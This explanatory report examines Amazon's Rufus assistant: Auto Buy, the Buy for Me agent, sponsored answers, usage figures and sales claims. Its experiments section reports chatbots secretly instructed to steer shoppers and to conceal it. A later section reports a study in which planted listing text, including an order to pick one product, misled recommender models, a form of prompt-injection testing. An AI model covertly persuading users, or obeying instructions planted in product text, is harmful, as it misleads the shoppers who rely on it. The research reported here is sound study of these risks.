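Shoppers on a product page could ask Rufus how the item's price had changed over the past 30 or 90 days. EcommerceBytes' *How Amazon AI Tool Helps Shoppers, Including to Spot Fake Discounts* describes Amazon's example of a shopper asking whether a moisturizer had been on sale in the past 30 days. Rufus replied with the current price, the sale price and the dates of the sale.

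A price history can expose a misleading discount, such as "40% off" an item that has cost the same for weeks, but 90 days is a short period for this. In *That Black Friday ‘deal’ might cost the same*, Komando (2026) describes buying a discounted air fryer and later finding it had cost the same in August. On Black Friday 2025 (28 November), a 90-day history went back only to 30 August and would have missed almost all of that month. Amazon extended the history to a year in 2026.

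The price history also covered only Amazon's prices, so it could not show whether another store was cheaper. Amazon reported in November 2026 that more than 100 million customers worldwide had used price history that year. Some may have done so without talking to the assistant, because by then a link next to the price opened the same information.

A price alert told the shopper when an item reached a chosen price. ConsumerAffairs' December 2025 guide, *Amazon Rufus price alerts*, explains that shoppers had to open Rufus in the app and type "Set price alert" or ask for one aloud, since the product page had no button for it. They also had to select the right size and color first, because the alert covered only that version of the product.

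When a customer set a price alert, Rufus showed the current price and the lowest price of the past 30 days, then asked for a target price. Any customer could set an alert, but only in the app, and those who had turned off notifications would not see it. Customers still decided whether to buy after an alert.

### Auto Buy, step by step

Members of Prime, Amazon's paid subscription program, could turn a price alert into an automatic order by ticking one more box. For example, a shopper could have a $100 pair of headphones ordered if the price fell by 30%, to $70.

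1. The shopper opens the product page in the app and tells Rufus, "Buy these headphones when they're 30% off."
2. Rufus asks the shopper to confirm the details. Thirty percent off $100 gives a target of $70. The shopper ticks a box labeled "Auto Buy" and creates the alert.
3. Amazon checks the price every 30 minutes. If it falls to $80, nothing happens.
4. The price reaches $70. At the next check, Amazon orders one pair, charges the shopper's default card and sends the headphones to the default address. It does not ask again.
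5. Amazon notifies the shopper, who has 24 hours to cancel for free.
6. If the price never reaches $70, the request expires after six months. The shopper can also cancel it earlier.

Amazon did not explain whether "30% off" referred to the current price or to a higher list price. If a pair of headphones selling for $100 had a list price of $120, 30% off the list price would be $84, only 16% below the current price. Shoppers could catch this at the confirmation step or avoid the problem by setting a target in dollars.

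Amazon promised in *It's the Season for Savings*, its press release for the 2025 Black Friday sales, that shoppers would "never miss limited-time holiday discounts". Checks every half hour cannot guarantee this, because a discount that lasted from 2:05 to 2:25 would fall between the checks at 2:00 and 2:30. Auto Buy also bought at the first price that met the target, so a shopper could miss a better discount a week later.

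*Amazon: Auto Buy Feature* (Cobalt_Blue_FF, 2026), a post on the bargain-hunting forum Slickdeals, listed several more limits. Auto Buy worked only for items that Amazon stored and shipped itself. Each customer could have up to 200 active requests, but only one per item and for a single unit. Coupons and promotional discounts did not apply. If the headphones cost $70 and the page offered a $5 coupon, a customer who clipped it would pay $65, but one who used Auto Buy would pay $70.

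The long wait could also lead to unwanted orders. Komando warned that an air fryer someone wanted in November could arrive in May. By then the shopper might have bought another one, moved house or changed the default card. The 24-hour cancellation window helps only if the shopper sees the notification in time. Before the 2025 sales, ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon's Black Friday 2025* advised readers to check their payment method, address and parental controls.

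Modern Retail tested the setup when Auto Buy came out and raised the possibility of accidental purchases, but did not report any. Will Haire, who runs a marketing agency for online merchants, told the publication that using the feature felt "a bit like handing the casino your credit card". He still thought easier checkouts would benefit Amazon and its sellers.

Some Slickdeals users disagreed about who would benefit from Auto Buy. One predicted that it would reduce impulse purchases, because people who had set a price would forget about the item until it dropped to that price. Others worried that Amazon would learn the most each customer was willing to pay and use this to charge them higher prices. They offered no evidence that Amazon did so, though a list of target prices would be valuable to a retailer.

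Juozas Kaziukėnas, the analyst who had criticized Rufus's recommendations a year earlier, doubted that many people would find Auto Buy inside a chatbot. Amazon later added it to the product page, according to Resell Calendar's *Amazon Rolls Out Auto-Buy Feature for Prime Members*.

### The claim of 20% savings

Amazon wrote that customers using Auto Buy were "saving on average 20% per purchase", but did not say which price it used as the baseline. The table shows how the percentage saved on the headphones bought at $70 changes with the baseline. The baseline prices other than $100 are invented.

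| Baseline | Price | Saving at $70 |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $120 | 42% |
| Price when the shopper made the request | $100 | 30% |
| Average price over the previous 90 days | $88 | 20% |
| Price with a coupon on the same day | $65 | None; Auto Buy costs 8% more |

The price at the time of the request is probably the most natural baseline for measuring savings, but even that could exaggerate them. If the shopper made the request during a brief price increase, part of the saving would just be the price returning to normal.

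The average saving per purchase also leaves out requests that never led to a purchase. Suppose ten people ask Auto Buy for the $100 headphones at 30% off. Two get them for $70 during a short sale, and the other eight give up waiting and pay $100. The average saving per Auto Buy purchase is 30%, but the group saved only $60 on $1,000 worth of headphones, or 6%.

Shoppers also chose their own target prices, so the 20% partly reflects how large a discount they asked for. EcomCrew, a trade blog for online sellers, observed that people who used Auto Buy were looking for deals and willing to wait. Many of them might have gotten the same sale price with a price alert, in which case Auto Buy saved them effort but no money. Others might not have bought the headphones without Auto Buy, in which case they spent $70 more than they would have otherwise.

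Amazon could have measured the real saving by offering Auto Buy to a random half of its Prime members and comparing what the two halves spent on similar products. It gave no such comparison with its claim. The 20% figure therefore plausibly describes completed orders, but it does not show that Auto Buy left customers with more money.

### Buying from other stores

Auto Buy covered products in Amazon's own store. In February 2025, Amazon introduced Shop Direct for products it did not sell. When a customer searched for a brand, some results came from other retailers, and a button took the customer to the retailer's website to buy the product.

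Buy for Me, which followed in April as a test for some US customers, let people buy such products without leaving Amazon's app. Tapping an item opened a page much like Amazon's usual product pages. Customers who tapped the Buy for Me button then confirmed the address, taxes, shipping fees and payment method on a checkout page, which was the last approval they gave. An AI agent running on Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude then went through the checkout on the retailer's website, using the customer's encrypted name, address and payment details.

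The retailer emailed a confirmation and handled delivery, returns and customer service. According to Amazon, the customer could track the order in Amazon's app but had to contact the retailer with questions. By November 2025, Rufus could also show Buy for Me and Shop Direct products.

Amazon reported that month that Buy for Me had grown from 65,000 products at launch, about seven months earlier, to more than 500,000. By March 2026, Amazon put the figure at tens of millions. Shop Direct as a whole included over 100 million products from more than 400,000 merchants. These figures count products on offer, not purchases. Amazon said it had referred customers to other stores millions of times, but it could not track whether those visits ended in a sale, according to Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026).

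The Information reported that most other companies had given up on this approach, in which agents browse a shop's website like a person, because many sites blocked the agents and the rest were hard for them to use accurately.

### Retailers who had not signed up

Some of the growth came from retailers who had never asked to take part. Angie Chua founded the stationery brand Bobo Design Studio in 2016 and had avoided selling on Amazon since then. In late December 2025, she noticed orders from email addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026) reported her case and similar complaints from four other merchants.

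Several of the complaints concerned errors rather than consent:

- Customers ordered products that Chua had sold out of or removed from the website. She canceled several of the orders and refunded the customers.
- Amazon's listing for one of her vinyl stickers showed a photo of a pair of pants, which she has never sold.
- After Amazon said it had removed the listings, incomplete pages with jumbled titles remained.
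- Sammy Gorin, an artist who sells paper goods, was able to use Buy for Me to order a product from a password-protected wholesale section. Those prices are for approved shops, which buy without paying sales tax.

BusinessCloud reported that two sellers gave the *Financial Times* similar accounts of orders for items that were out of stock, mislabeled or wrongly priced. These errors also affected shoppers, who could check the address and total before approving an order but could not know that the retailer no longer sold the item.

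GeekWire reported that Amazon's system checks a brand's website to confirm a product's price and availability. The orders Chua received show that this check sometimes failed, but not how often. An anonymous merchant on Reddit reported that 28% of Buy for Me orders had ended in chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a payment the cardholder disputes. The post, quoted in Value Added Resource's *Amazon’s “Buy For Me” Agentic AI Sparks Backlash*, described only about a dozen orders, so the 28% may represent only three or four disputes.

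Some merchants objected even when orders went through correctly. Amanda Stewart, founder of the children's clothing brand Mochi Kids, found about 4,000 of its products on Amazon. One of the brands it stocks forbids sales there, and Stewart had to explain that Mochi Kids had not listed the items. Emi Moon, who runs a digital art brand, wanted Amazon to ask merchants for permission instead of leaving them to opt out.

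Amazon replied that both programs were tests that helped customers find new products and brought retailers additional sales. It said that it had received positive feedback and that "businesses can opt out at any time" by email. At launch, the company had written that brands "have the choice if they want to participate", but Chua and Stewart learned of the program only after orders had arrived, so they could not make that choice beforehand.

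The number of retailers affected is unclear. Chua's online survey had drawn 145 responses from brands that believed Amazon had listed them without consent, and IBTimes UK's *Amazon's AI Hypocrisy* later put the number at over 180. That is a tiny share of 400,000 merchants, but the survey mostly reached people who had heard about the dispute, and others may not have known that Amazon was listing their products.

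The complaints drew extra attention because Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 to stop Perplexity's shopping agent from buying things in Amazon's store. Amazon argued that such agents should respect a website's decision whether to take part, and the retailers wanted Amazon to follow the same rule.

In March 2026 Amazon began letting merchants send it their catalogs, prices and stock levels through the services they already used to supply other shopping sites. Amanda Doerr, the Amazon vice president in charge, told Modern Retail that this would give Amazon complete data without collecting it from public web pages. Kaziukėnas thought the change would improve Amazon's data but saw no clear benefit for merchants. In November, Amazon added a free portal where merchants could confirm that they owned a website and connect its catalog themselves (Schock, 2026, *Amazon Shop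 Direct*). The feeds and the portal could prevent errors like the photo of the pants, but only for retailers who chose to use them.

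## Advertising in the answers

Most of Amazon's ad revenue comes from sponsored listings in search results, according to Modern Retail's *Why Amazon discontinued its AI-powered Rufus chatbot for Alexa shopping agent*. Sellers bid for these places and pay when a shopper clicks. Marketplace Pulse's *Rufus, ChatGPT, and the Agentic Ad Convergence* puts Amazon's ad revenue at more than $70 billion over the twelve months to March 2026.

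A chatbot that answered questions well could draw shoppers away from the sponsored listings in Amazon's search results. Reuters' *When Amazon's new AI tool answers shoppers' queries, who benefits?* (2024) cites a count from 2020 and 2021 that found an average of nine sponsored listings in Amazon's results, twice as many as in Walmart's and four times as many as in Target's. By late 2024, Rufus was recommending about five products at a time, too few to fit nine ads, and a single ad would take up about a fifth of the list.

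Rufus did not appear to favor advertisers at launch. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that this was probably necessary, because shoppers who stopped trusting the answers would stop asking questions. Michael Pachter of Wedbush Securities expected sponsored results anyway, because Amazon would otherwise be giving up revenue. Sponsored results appeared about seven months later.

### Sponsored products in the chat

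In September 2024, Amazon told advertisers that their ads "may appear in Rufus-related placements", in a notice quoted by TechRadar's *Amazon's AI personal shopper is sharing ads with its advice*. Amazon chose the ads based on the shopper's search terms and the context of the conversation, according to *Amazon quietly brings ads to its genAI search engine Rufus* (Stambor, 2024). The company would not show the trade publication Adweek what the ads looked like. It also left Rufus out of the figures it gave advertisers, so they could not tell how their ads performed there.

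According to the notice, Rufus might also write text to accompany an ad. A sponsored pair of winter gloves on a search page appears with the seller's own title and picture, but in the chat Rufus could add a sentence about why the gloves suited the shopper's plans. That sentence would look much like Rufus's ordinary advice. Amazon has not published Rufus's instructions for writing such text.

Most early ads promoted single items, and video ads for brands appeared later, according to Intentwise, a company that sells software to Amazon advertisers. Advertisers could not choose to advertise in Rufus specifically.

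Amazon projected that Rufus would indirectly add over $700 million to its operating profit in 2025, according to a Business Insider report on internal planning documents, which Smith (2025) recounts in *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant Rufus is so effective*. The projection included revenue from ads in Rufus's answers, but Smith does not give the ads' share.

### Sponsored questions

Amazon introduced a second kind of ad on 11 November 2025, PPC Land reported. These sponsored prompts were tappable questions about an advertised product or brand. A leaked sales presentation gave the example "Why choose [brand] shirt?", according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon reveals pricing and measurement details for sponsored ads inside Rufus* (2026).

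The questions appeared in search results and on product pages, and tapping one either opened Rufus or showed a reply on the same page. Amazon's software wrote both the question and the reply, using the product page, the seller's Brand Store (a brand's own section of Amazon), data from the ad campaign and other material. Amazon Ads' *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026) compares the feature to a "24/7 virtual product expert". The question "Why choose this shirt?" calls only for reasons to buy it, while an independent expert would also mention the product's faults.

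Rufus also suggested unpaid questions on product pages. In its March 2026 announcement to advertisers, Amazon Ads did not explain how shoppers could tell paid questions from unpaid ones.

The prompts were free for advertisers until 25 March 2026, when Amazon began charging for each click. PPC Land explained that sellers did not bid separately for prompts, because the price depended on their existing bids for ordinary ads. Amazon enrolled existing US campaigns automatically, except those of authors and publishers. Sellers could pause a prompt, but their list showed only prompts that someone had already clicked, so once charging began, a seller might pay for a click before seeing the prompt's wording.

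Advertisers received much more information than in 2024. For each prompt, they could see the text, how often it appeared, the clicks, the cost, and the orders that followed within seven days. They could not read the conversations, according to EMARKETER's *Rufus ads open a window into Amazon’s AI*.

Few shoppers seem to have clicked on the chatbot ads at first, though the figures come from only one seller. Paladone, which sells lamps and toys, told The Information that these ads had brought it 88 clicks since the start of 2026, compared with 500,000 from all its Amazon ads. EMARKETER put the price at around 31 cents a click, against 50 to 70 cents for Amazon's usual ads. The prompts also named a particular brand, which made them less appealing to shoppers who were still deciding what kind of lamp to buy.

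Amazon's own figures are more favorable. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) reported that nearly 20% of shoppers who interacted with a prompt continued the conversation about that brand, and that adding prompts to a brand's ad increased conversions (purchases) by 6%. Marketplace Pulse pointed out that the 20% figure measures conversation rather than buying. The 6% figure is more relevant to advertisers, but Amazon did not explain how it measured the increase.

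### Relevance and trust

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, argues that conversation creates more chances to show people relevant products, "many of which will be organic and some of which will be sponsored". Organic products are ones nobody has paid to promote. Amazon tells advertisers that a shopper who asks for a lamp for a child's room reveals more than one who types "lamp". An ad chosen with that information could be more useful than an ordinary sponsored listing.

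Critics doubt that Amazon will put the shopper first. In a 2023 antitrust lawsuit, the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of favoring its own products in search results over ones it knew to be better, and of giving the top places to sellers who spent the most on ads. Amazon denied this. Reuters also noted that Amazon once let marketers place products in customers' baby registries without their knowledge, but has since stopped.

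Shoppers can scroll past sponsored search listings because each one is separate from the results around it. In a chat, the same model may describe both the sponsored product and its competitors, and shoppers cannot easily tell whether payment affected the wording. Stambor thought people would probably accept ads in a chatbot as they do in search, provided the ads were relevant and clearly labeled.

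### Experiments on steering shoppers

Researchers have tested whether a chatbot can influence a purchase without the shopper noticing, though not with Rufus. In an early experiment in January 2024, just before Amazon announced Rufus, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues had 528 people in the UK choose between two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, which had similar prices and ratings on Amazon (*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, 2024).

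Each participant first spent ten minutes asking an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 about the books. The researchers had secretly told the assistant to favor one book by emphasizing its strengths and playing down its weaknesses, without lying. Reversing the instruction changed the choice of about 36% of participants. The assistant influenced people who noticed the steering as well as the 39% who did not.

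The 36% figure compares steering toward one book with steering toward the other. The experiment had no neutral assistant, but the results for one would presumably have fallen in between, so the average effect of steering in one direction would be about 18 percentage points. The choice was also hypothetical, and people with no strong preference between two similar novels are easy to sway. On the other hand, the researchers told participants that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and real shoppers might be less suspicious.

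*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used a more realistic task. The researchers asked 2,012 US e-book readers to pick a book from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles, using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five recent models. They made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so someone who chose at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

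| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

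A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

Putting sponsored books first in the chat made no statistically significant difference to the share of people who chose them, compared with the search page. That share more than doubled when the researchers told the model to persuade people. The warning and labels reduced the share by only 5.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. The researchers suggest that people saw the label but did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments.

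The chatbot's treatment of the other books affected participants' choices more than its praise for the sponsored ones. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot warned them about the alternatives or described the alternatives only briefly. This would be hard to spot in a Rufus answer, because a short description of a competing product looks normal.

The results suggest that the wording of Rufus's answers mattered more than the presence of a sponsored product. There is no evidence that Amazon told Rufus to persuade shoppers to buy sponsored products. If Rufus described them neutrally, the effect was probably small, but if it urged shoppers to buy them, an ad label would have given little protection. The study covered only inexpensive books, though, and people may be harder to persuade when spending several hundred dollars of their own money.

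### Models that favor a product without payment

Language models can also make biased recommendations when nobody has told them to promote anything. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) tested this with shopping requests, research papers and job applications. Each shopping test offered a model five products, one that met all the shopper's requirements and four that each failed to meet one requirement.

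The researchers then added a sentence to one of the worse products, such as a claim that thousands had sold in the past month, a "flash sale" offer, or an order to ignore the other options. The table shows how often four models picked the right product across 200 test cases, before and after the addition.

| Model | Claim of high sales | Flash sale | Order to pick the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% → 62.5% | 86.5% → 84.0% | 86.5% → 40.5% |
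| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% → 55.5% | 72.0% → 72.5% | 92.5% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% → 66.5% | 86.0% → 68.0% | 86.0% → 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.5% → 71.0% | 89.5% → 90.0% | 89.5% → 88.0% |

Only the sales claim misled all four models. High sales can be a sensible reason to choose a product, but the popular product here lacked something the shopper had asked for. Small changes in the table mean little because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy varied by 20 points between tests even before the researchers added anything.

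GPT-4o lost 19.5 points because of the sales claim, but only 8.5 when its instructions included a warning. In the hiring test, the added text had almost no effect on GPT-4o when the gap in quality was larger, with the weaker candidates missing two of three requirements instead of one. But Amazon's store has thousands of similar gloves and chargers, so close decisions are common there.

Tang and colleagues mention Rufus as an example of a shopping assistant but did not test it, and Amazon has not said that Rufus used any of the four models they did test. If Rufus had the same weakness, a seller could have influenced its recommendations by rewording a listing, without buying an ad.

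### Amazon's own brands, and the missing audit

No one appears to have published an independent audit of whether Rufus favored sponsored products or Amazon's own brands. Studies of Amazon's older systems give some reason to check. *When the Umpire is also a Player* (2021) found that, among the related products Amazon suggests beside an item, sponsored suggestions favored Amazon's own brands significantly more than unsponsored ones did. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, recorded real searches through a browser extension and found that Amazon's brands ranked higher than similar products from other companies.

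The closest thing to an audit of Rufus came from AMALYTIX, a company that advises Amazon sellers. In 2024 it used 500 popular search terms to collect more than 1,300 products that Rufus recommended. Amazon Basics, Amazon's best-known house brand, made up 0.6% of them, or about eight products, PPC Land reported. This is evidence against heavy favoritism but does not rule out a milder kind, because the reported figure covers only Amazon Basics and comes without a comparison to ordinary search.

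Amazon can also profit from other companies' products by charging sellers fees to store and ship them. It stored and shipped 94% of the items in the sample. But shoppers like fast delivery and many popular sellers use the service, so the figure could be that high even if Rufus does not favor Amazon.

By contrast, Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Rufus and the AI shopping war* claims that Amazon Basics appeared in 41% of results and that Amazon itself sold 83% of the recommended products. The article attributes this to "independent research" without naming a study, and its author works for a company that sells competing technology. If 0.6% of products were Amazon Basics, as AMALYTIX reported, and each answer had five products, the brand could have appeared in at most 3% of answers, not 41%. The AMALYTIX figure is more credible because the company described how it collected the products.

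A proper audit would be laborious because Amazon offered no automated way to question Rufus and a single round of questions might not be enough. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, collected 1,536 answers to product questions from ChatGPT and Google's AI services and found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated a request. An auditor would also need to compare Rufus's answers when a seller's ads were running and when they were paused.

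A larger study of Alexa for Shopping, the successor to Rufus, collected 12,810 recommendations in May and June 2026. Only 14.3% were for products that also had a sponsored listing on the matching search page, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon's AI Recommends Products Your Search Rank Can't Reach*. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's AI Doesn't Read the Rankings* concluded that advertising on the search page did not yet seem to get products into the assistant's answers. That is reasonable, but ads could still help indirectly by increasing a product's sales and reviews, which make an assistant more likely to recommend it.

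## How many people used Rufus and whether it raised sales

Amazon reported that more than 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025 and that Rufus added nearly $12 billion in annualized sales. Outside data confirm that many people used it. It is much less certain whether Rufus made them buy more, because Amazon has not published an experiment comparing customers who had Rufus with customers who did not.

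### Amazon's figures

Nearly all the figures come from four announcements. Chief executive Andy Jassy gave the first set on an investor call, according to Amazon's *AMZN Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Amazon published a slightly different set the next month, when it announced new features for Rufus. It then updated the user and sales totals in its results for the end of 2025. The last growth rates before Amazon retired the Rufus name come from another investor call, reported in Modern Retail's *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant is gaining traction* (2026).

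| Date | Customers who used Rufus | Monthly users, change over a year | Interactions, change over a year | Incremental sales, annualized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | 250 million so far that year | +140% | +210% | "On track" for over $10 billion |
| November 2025 | Over 250 million so far that year | +149% | +210% | – |
| 5 February 2026 | Over 300 million in 2025 | – | – | Nearly $12 billion |
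| 29 April 2026 | – | +115% | +400% ("engagement") | – |

In the autumn of 2025, Amazon announced two different growth rates for monthly users, and it has not explained the difference. The growth in interactions is the same in both announcements, so they probably cover about the same period but count users differently. The November page refers to "monthly average users", while Jassy spoke of "monthly users".

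Amazon also never published the number of monthly users, so the growth rates can't be converted into numbers of people. An increase of 140% could mean a rise from 10 million to 24 million or from 50 million to 120 million. A year earlier, Rufus had been open to all US customers for only about three months and had barely reached other countries, so some of the growth came from making it available to more people.

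Interactions grew faster than users. In October 2025 Rufus had 2.4 times as many monthly users and 3.1 times as many interactions as a year before, or about 30% more interactions per user. The April figures imply 2.3 times as many interactions per user, if "engagement" means the same as interactions. People may have interacted more because they found Rufus more useful, but Amazon had also added more features to tap on, including price histories and sponsored questions.

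### What counted as using Rufus

Amazon has not said what a customer had to do to count as a user. Its user figures might cover only customers who typed or spoke a question, or they might also include those who tapped a suggested question on a product page or opened the chat by mistake.

The totals of 250 million and 300 million appear to include everyone who used Rufus at least once during the year. Someone who used it only once, to ask when a package would arrive, would count the same as someone who consulted it before every purchase. A total like this can only rise during the year. The increase of about 50 million between late October and the end of December shows that new people tried Rufus during the holiday season, but not how many kept using it.

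The 300 million must include many customers outside the United States, because it is close to the country's population. It also can't be compared directly with the 400 million users that Digital Commerce 360 reported for Alexa for Shopping in October 2026, because shoppers could reach the new assistant from the main search bar.

### Measurements from outside Amazon

The most detailed outside figures come from Sensor Tower, a company that measures app and website use. *Retail Embraces AI* (Greider, 2025) reports that, in Sensor Tower's data, Rufus users accounted for 30% of Amazon app sessions on 1 November 2025. The share peaked at 40% on Black Friday, 28 November, and ended the month at 38%.

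These shares are high for a chatbot that most shoppers had to open through an icon or a button. Greider does not define a session with Rufus, so a single tap on a suggested question may have counted as one. Sensor Tower's figures come from people who agreed to let it record their activity, through what the podcast Retailgentic calls a "double opt-in". These people may shop online more than average or be more willing to try new features.

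A later analysis followed 60,000 US shoppers through the holiday season and into the spring (Simpson 2026, *From Scroll to Sold*). During the holidays, sessions with Rufus rose by nearly 90% from their October level, while other sessions hardly increased. But during Amazon's Big Spring Sale, even heavy users temporarily stopped using Rufus.

Greider and Simpson, both writing for Sensor Tower, attribute these opposite changes to shoppers looking for deals. Greider suggests that shoppers may have turned to Rufus before Black Friday because they wanted the best deals, while Simpson argues that deal hunters in the spring preferred to browse. Each explanation could be right about its own sale, but neither is a reliable basis for predicting whether shoppers will use Rufus more in the next one.

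Soper and Day cite a September 2025 Adobe survey in which more than a third of US consumers said they had used AI to help them shop online, mostly to research products. The survey included ChatGPT and other chatbots, so it doesn't show how many people used Rufus. Some people may also have tapped a question on a product page without realizing that an AI would answer it. Emily Pfeiffer, an analyst at Forrester Research, told the reporters that she did not expect such tools to have "a huge impact" on that year's holiday shopping.

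### The claim that users were 60% more likely to buy

Amazon wrote in its October 2025 results that shoppers using Rufus were "60% more likely to complete a purchase". In a November announcement, it put the figure at over 60% and specified that this meant a purchase on the same shopping trip. Jassy repeated the figure in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Q4 Results Show Agentic Shopping Push Beyond AI Spending*. Amazon did not publish the share of shopping trips that ended in a purchase, either for shoppers who used Rufus or for those who did not.

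The 60% figure compares people who chose to use Rufus with people who chose not to. If the first group was already more likely to buy, this selection effect would produce a gap even if Rufus did not influence purchases.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that determined shoppers buy something on 20% of their trips and browsers on 5%, whether or not they use Rufus. If determined shoppers make 60% of the trips with Rufus but only 25% of the others, then 14% of trips with Rufus would end in a purchase, compared with about 9% of the others, even though Rufus had no effect on sales.

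| | 2,000 trips with Rufus | 2,000 trips without Rufus |
|---|---|---|
| Trips by determined shoppers | 1,200 | 500 |
| Their purchases (20%) | 240 | 100 |
| Trips by browsers | 800 | 1,500 |
| Their purchases (5%) | 40 | 75 |
| All purchases | 280 | 175 |
| Conversion | 14% | 8.75% |

Suppose shoppers buy something on 14% of trips with Rufus and 8.75% of trips without it, but Rufus causes none of those purchases. Shoppers would still be 60% more likely to buy on trips with Rufus. If Rufus instead put off one in ten of those buyers, conversion on its trips would be 12.6%, which is still 44% higher than on trips without it.

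Shoppers who already intend to buy something are probably more likely to use Rufus. People usually ask whether a jacket is machine washable when they are already thinking of buying it. Longer shopping trips also give people more time to try the chatbot and to find something they want. From late 2025, customers could tell Rufus to reorder their usual coffee. That trip would count as a success for Rufus even if the customer would otherwise have bought the coffee through the Buy Again tab.

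Selection could also make the 60% understate Rufus's effect, if Rufus attracted mostly people who weren't planning to buy and few who already knew what they wanted. Someone who asks about a late delivery, for example, may have no plans to buy anything, and someone who knows exactly which batteries to get doesn't need advice.

Sensor Tower's data suggest that Rufus mainly attracted people who were ready to buy. Simpson found that shoppers who used Rufus were 2.74 times as likely to buy as those who didn't, and that more than half of the sessions with the most interaction ended in a purchase. Simpson concludes that "Rufus doesn't create demand; it reveals it." The correlation doesn't prove this, since a very helpful chatbot would produce the same pattern. But a few answers about products are unlikely to have nearly tripled anyone's chance of buying.

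The gap in conversion rates also depends on what is compared. Simpson says that sessions with Rufus converted at roughly twice the rate of sessions without it, on both the website and the app. On Black Friday, sessions with Rufus made up about 40% of the total but 66% of purchases, according to the podcast Retail Media Breakfast Club, which works out to a conversion rate 2.9 times that of other sessions. Greider, who writes for the same company as Simpson, cautions that Rufus users may simply have had higher incomes or been closer to a decision.

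On Black Friday, the number of sessions that ended in a purchase doubled from the previous 30 days among Rufus users and rose by 20% among other shoppers. The Rufus figure can rise because more people use Rufus, even if the share of sessions that end in a purchase stays the same. Some press coverage, including *Rufus surges Amazon Black Friday purchases by 100%* (Çıtak, 2025), still took the difference as a sign that Rufus improved conversion.

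Suppose the app has 100 sessions on an ordinary day, 30 of them with Rufus, and 140 on Black Friday, 56 of them with Rufus, which matches Sensor Tower's shares of 30% and 40%. Sessions with Rufus would then have grown by 87% and the others by 20%. If shoppers in each group were as likely to buy as before, purchases would grow by the same percentages, and the gap between them would be most of the difference that Çıtak reports. The growth in Rufus sessions probably explains somewhat less of the difference than this, because Rufus's share had already been rising through November.

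### What "incremental" would require

PPC Land describes the $12 billion in incremental sales as purchases that customers might not have made without Rufus. To measure incremental sales, Amazon would have to estimate what the same customers would have bought without Rufus.

The most reliable way to measure whether Rufus raised sales is a randomized experiment. Suppose Amazon hid Rufus from a million customers chosen at random and left it on for another million. If the first group spent $200 million over three months and the second spent $204 million, the incremental sales would be $4 million, even if customers in the second group spent $50 million on shopping trips in which they used Rufus.

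The comparison has to include everyone in both groups, even those who never opened the chatbot. Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of determined shoppers, but that balance is lost if Amazon looks only at people who chose to use Rufus. The experiment also has to last long enough to distinguish extra purchases from earlier ones. If Rufus leads a customer to buy headphones in November instead of December, total sales over the two months don't change.

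Amazon gave US customers access to Rufus in waves over more than five months, and could have run such an experiment by choosing each wave at random. It may well have done so, but it has published no results.

The figure is also uncertain because it is "annualized", which usually means that a company measured a shorter period and scaled the result up to a year. If Rufus added $1 billion in December, for example, the annualized figure would be $12 billion, even though few months are as busy as December. Amazon did not say which period it used, so it is unclear whether Rufus added nearly $12 billion over all of 2025 or only reached that rate toward the end of the year.

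Amazon's $12 billion figure for Rufus is large for a chatbot but would be only about 2% of the company's 2025 net sales outside its cloud business, which were $588 billion. It works out to $40 for each of Rufus's 300 million users. The share of all purchases may be lower than 2%, because outside sellers supply about 60% of the items sold in Amazon's store, and net sales include only Amazon's fees on those items. Amazon did not say whether the $12 billion counts those fees or the full prices customers paid.

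### Downstream impact

The sales estimate relies on a measure that Amazon internally calls "downstream impact", according to Smith. Amazon uses it to estimate how much extra spending a feature leads to across its store. For Rufus, it tracks purchases made within seven days after a conversation with the chatbot.

The seven-day window can capture purchases that a measure limited to one trip would miss, such as when a shopper asks Rufus about running shoes on Monday, thinks about the answer, and buys a pair on Thursday. But many people who ask would have bought shoes by Thursday even without Rufus. Smith does not say whether or how Amazon subtracts those purchases.

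Amazon's $12 billion total probably excludes at least some purchases that would have happened without Rufus. If Rufus was involved in even a tenth of Amazon's $588 billion in sales, those purchases would have totaled almost $59 billion. Amazon seems to have either removed most of the purchases it expected to happen anyway or counted only a narrow set of purchases that followed a conversation.

Amazon's $12 billion sales estimate also gives reason to doubt that Rufus caused the whole 60% difference in conversion. Suppose shoppers used Rufus on 10% of their trips, a guess well below Sensor Tower's November figures. If Rufus had raised their chance of buying by 60% on those trips, it would have caused nearly 6% of all purchases, or about $33 billion. Amazon claimed little more than a third of that, so at that level of use, most of the 60% would have come from selection. If shoppers used Rufus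 on only about 3.5% of trips, however, Rufus could have caused the whole difference.

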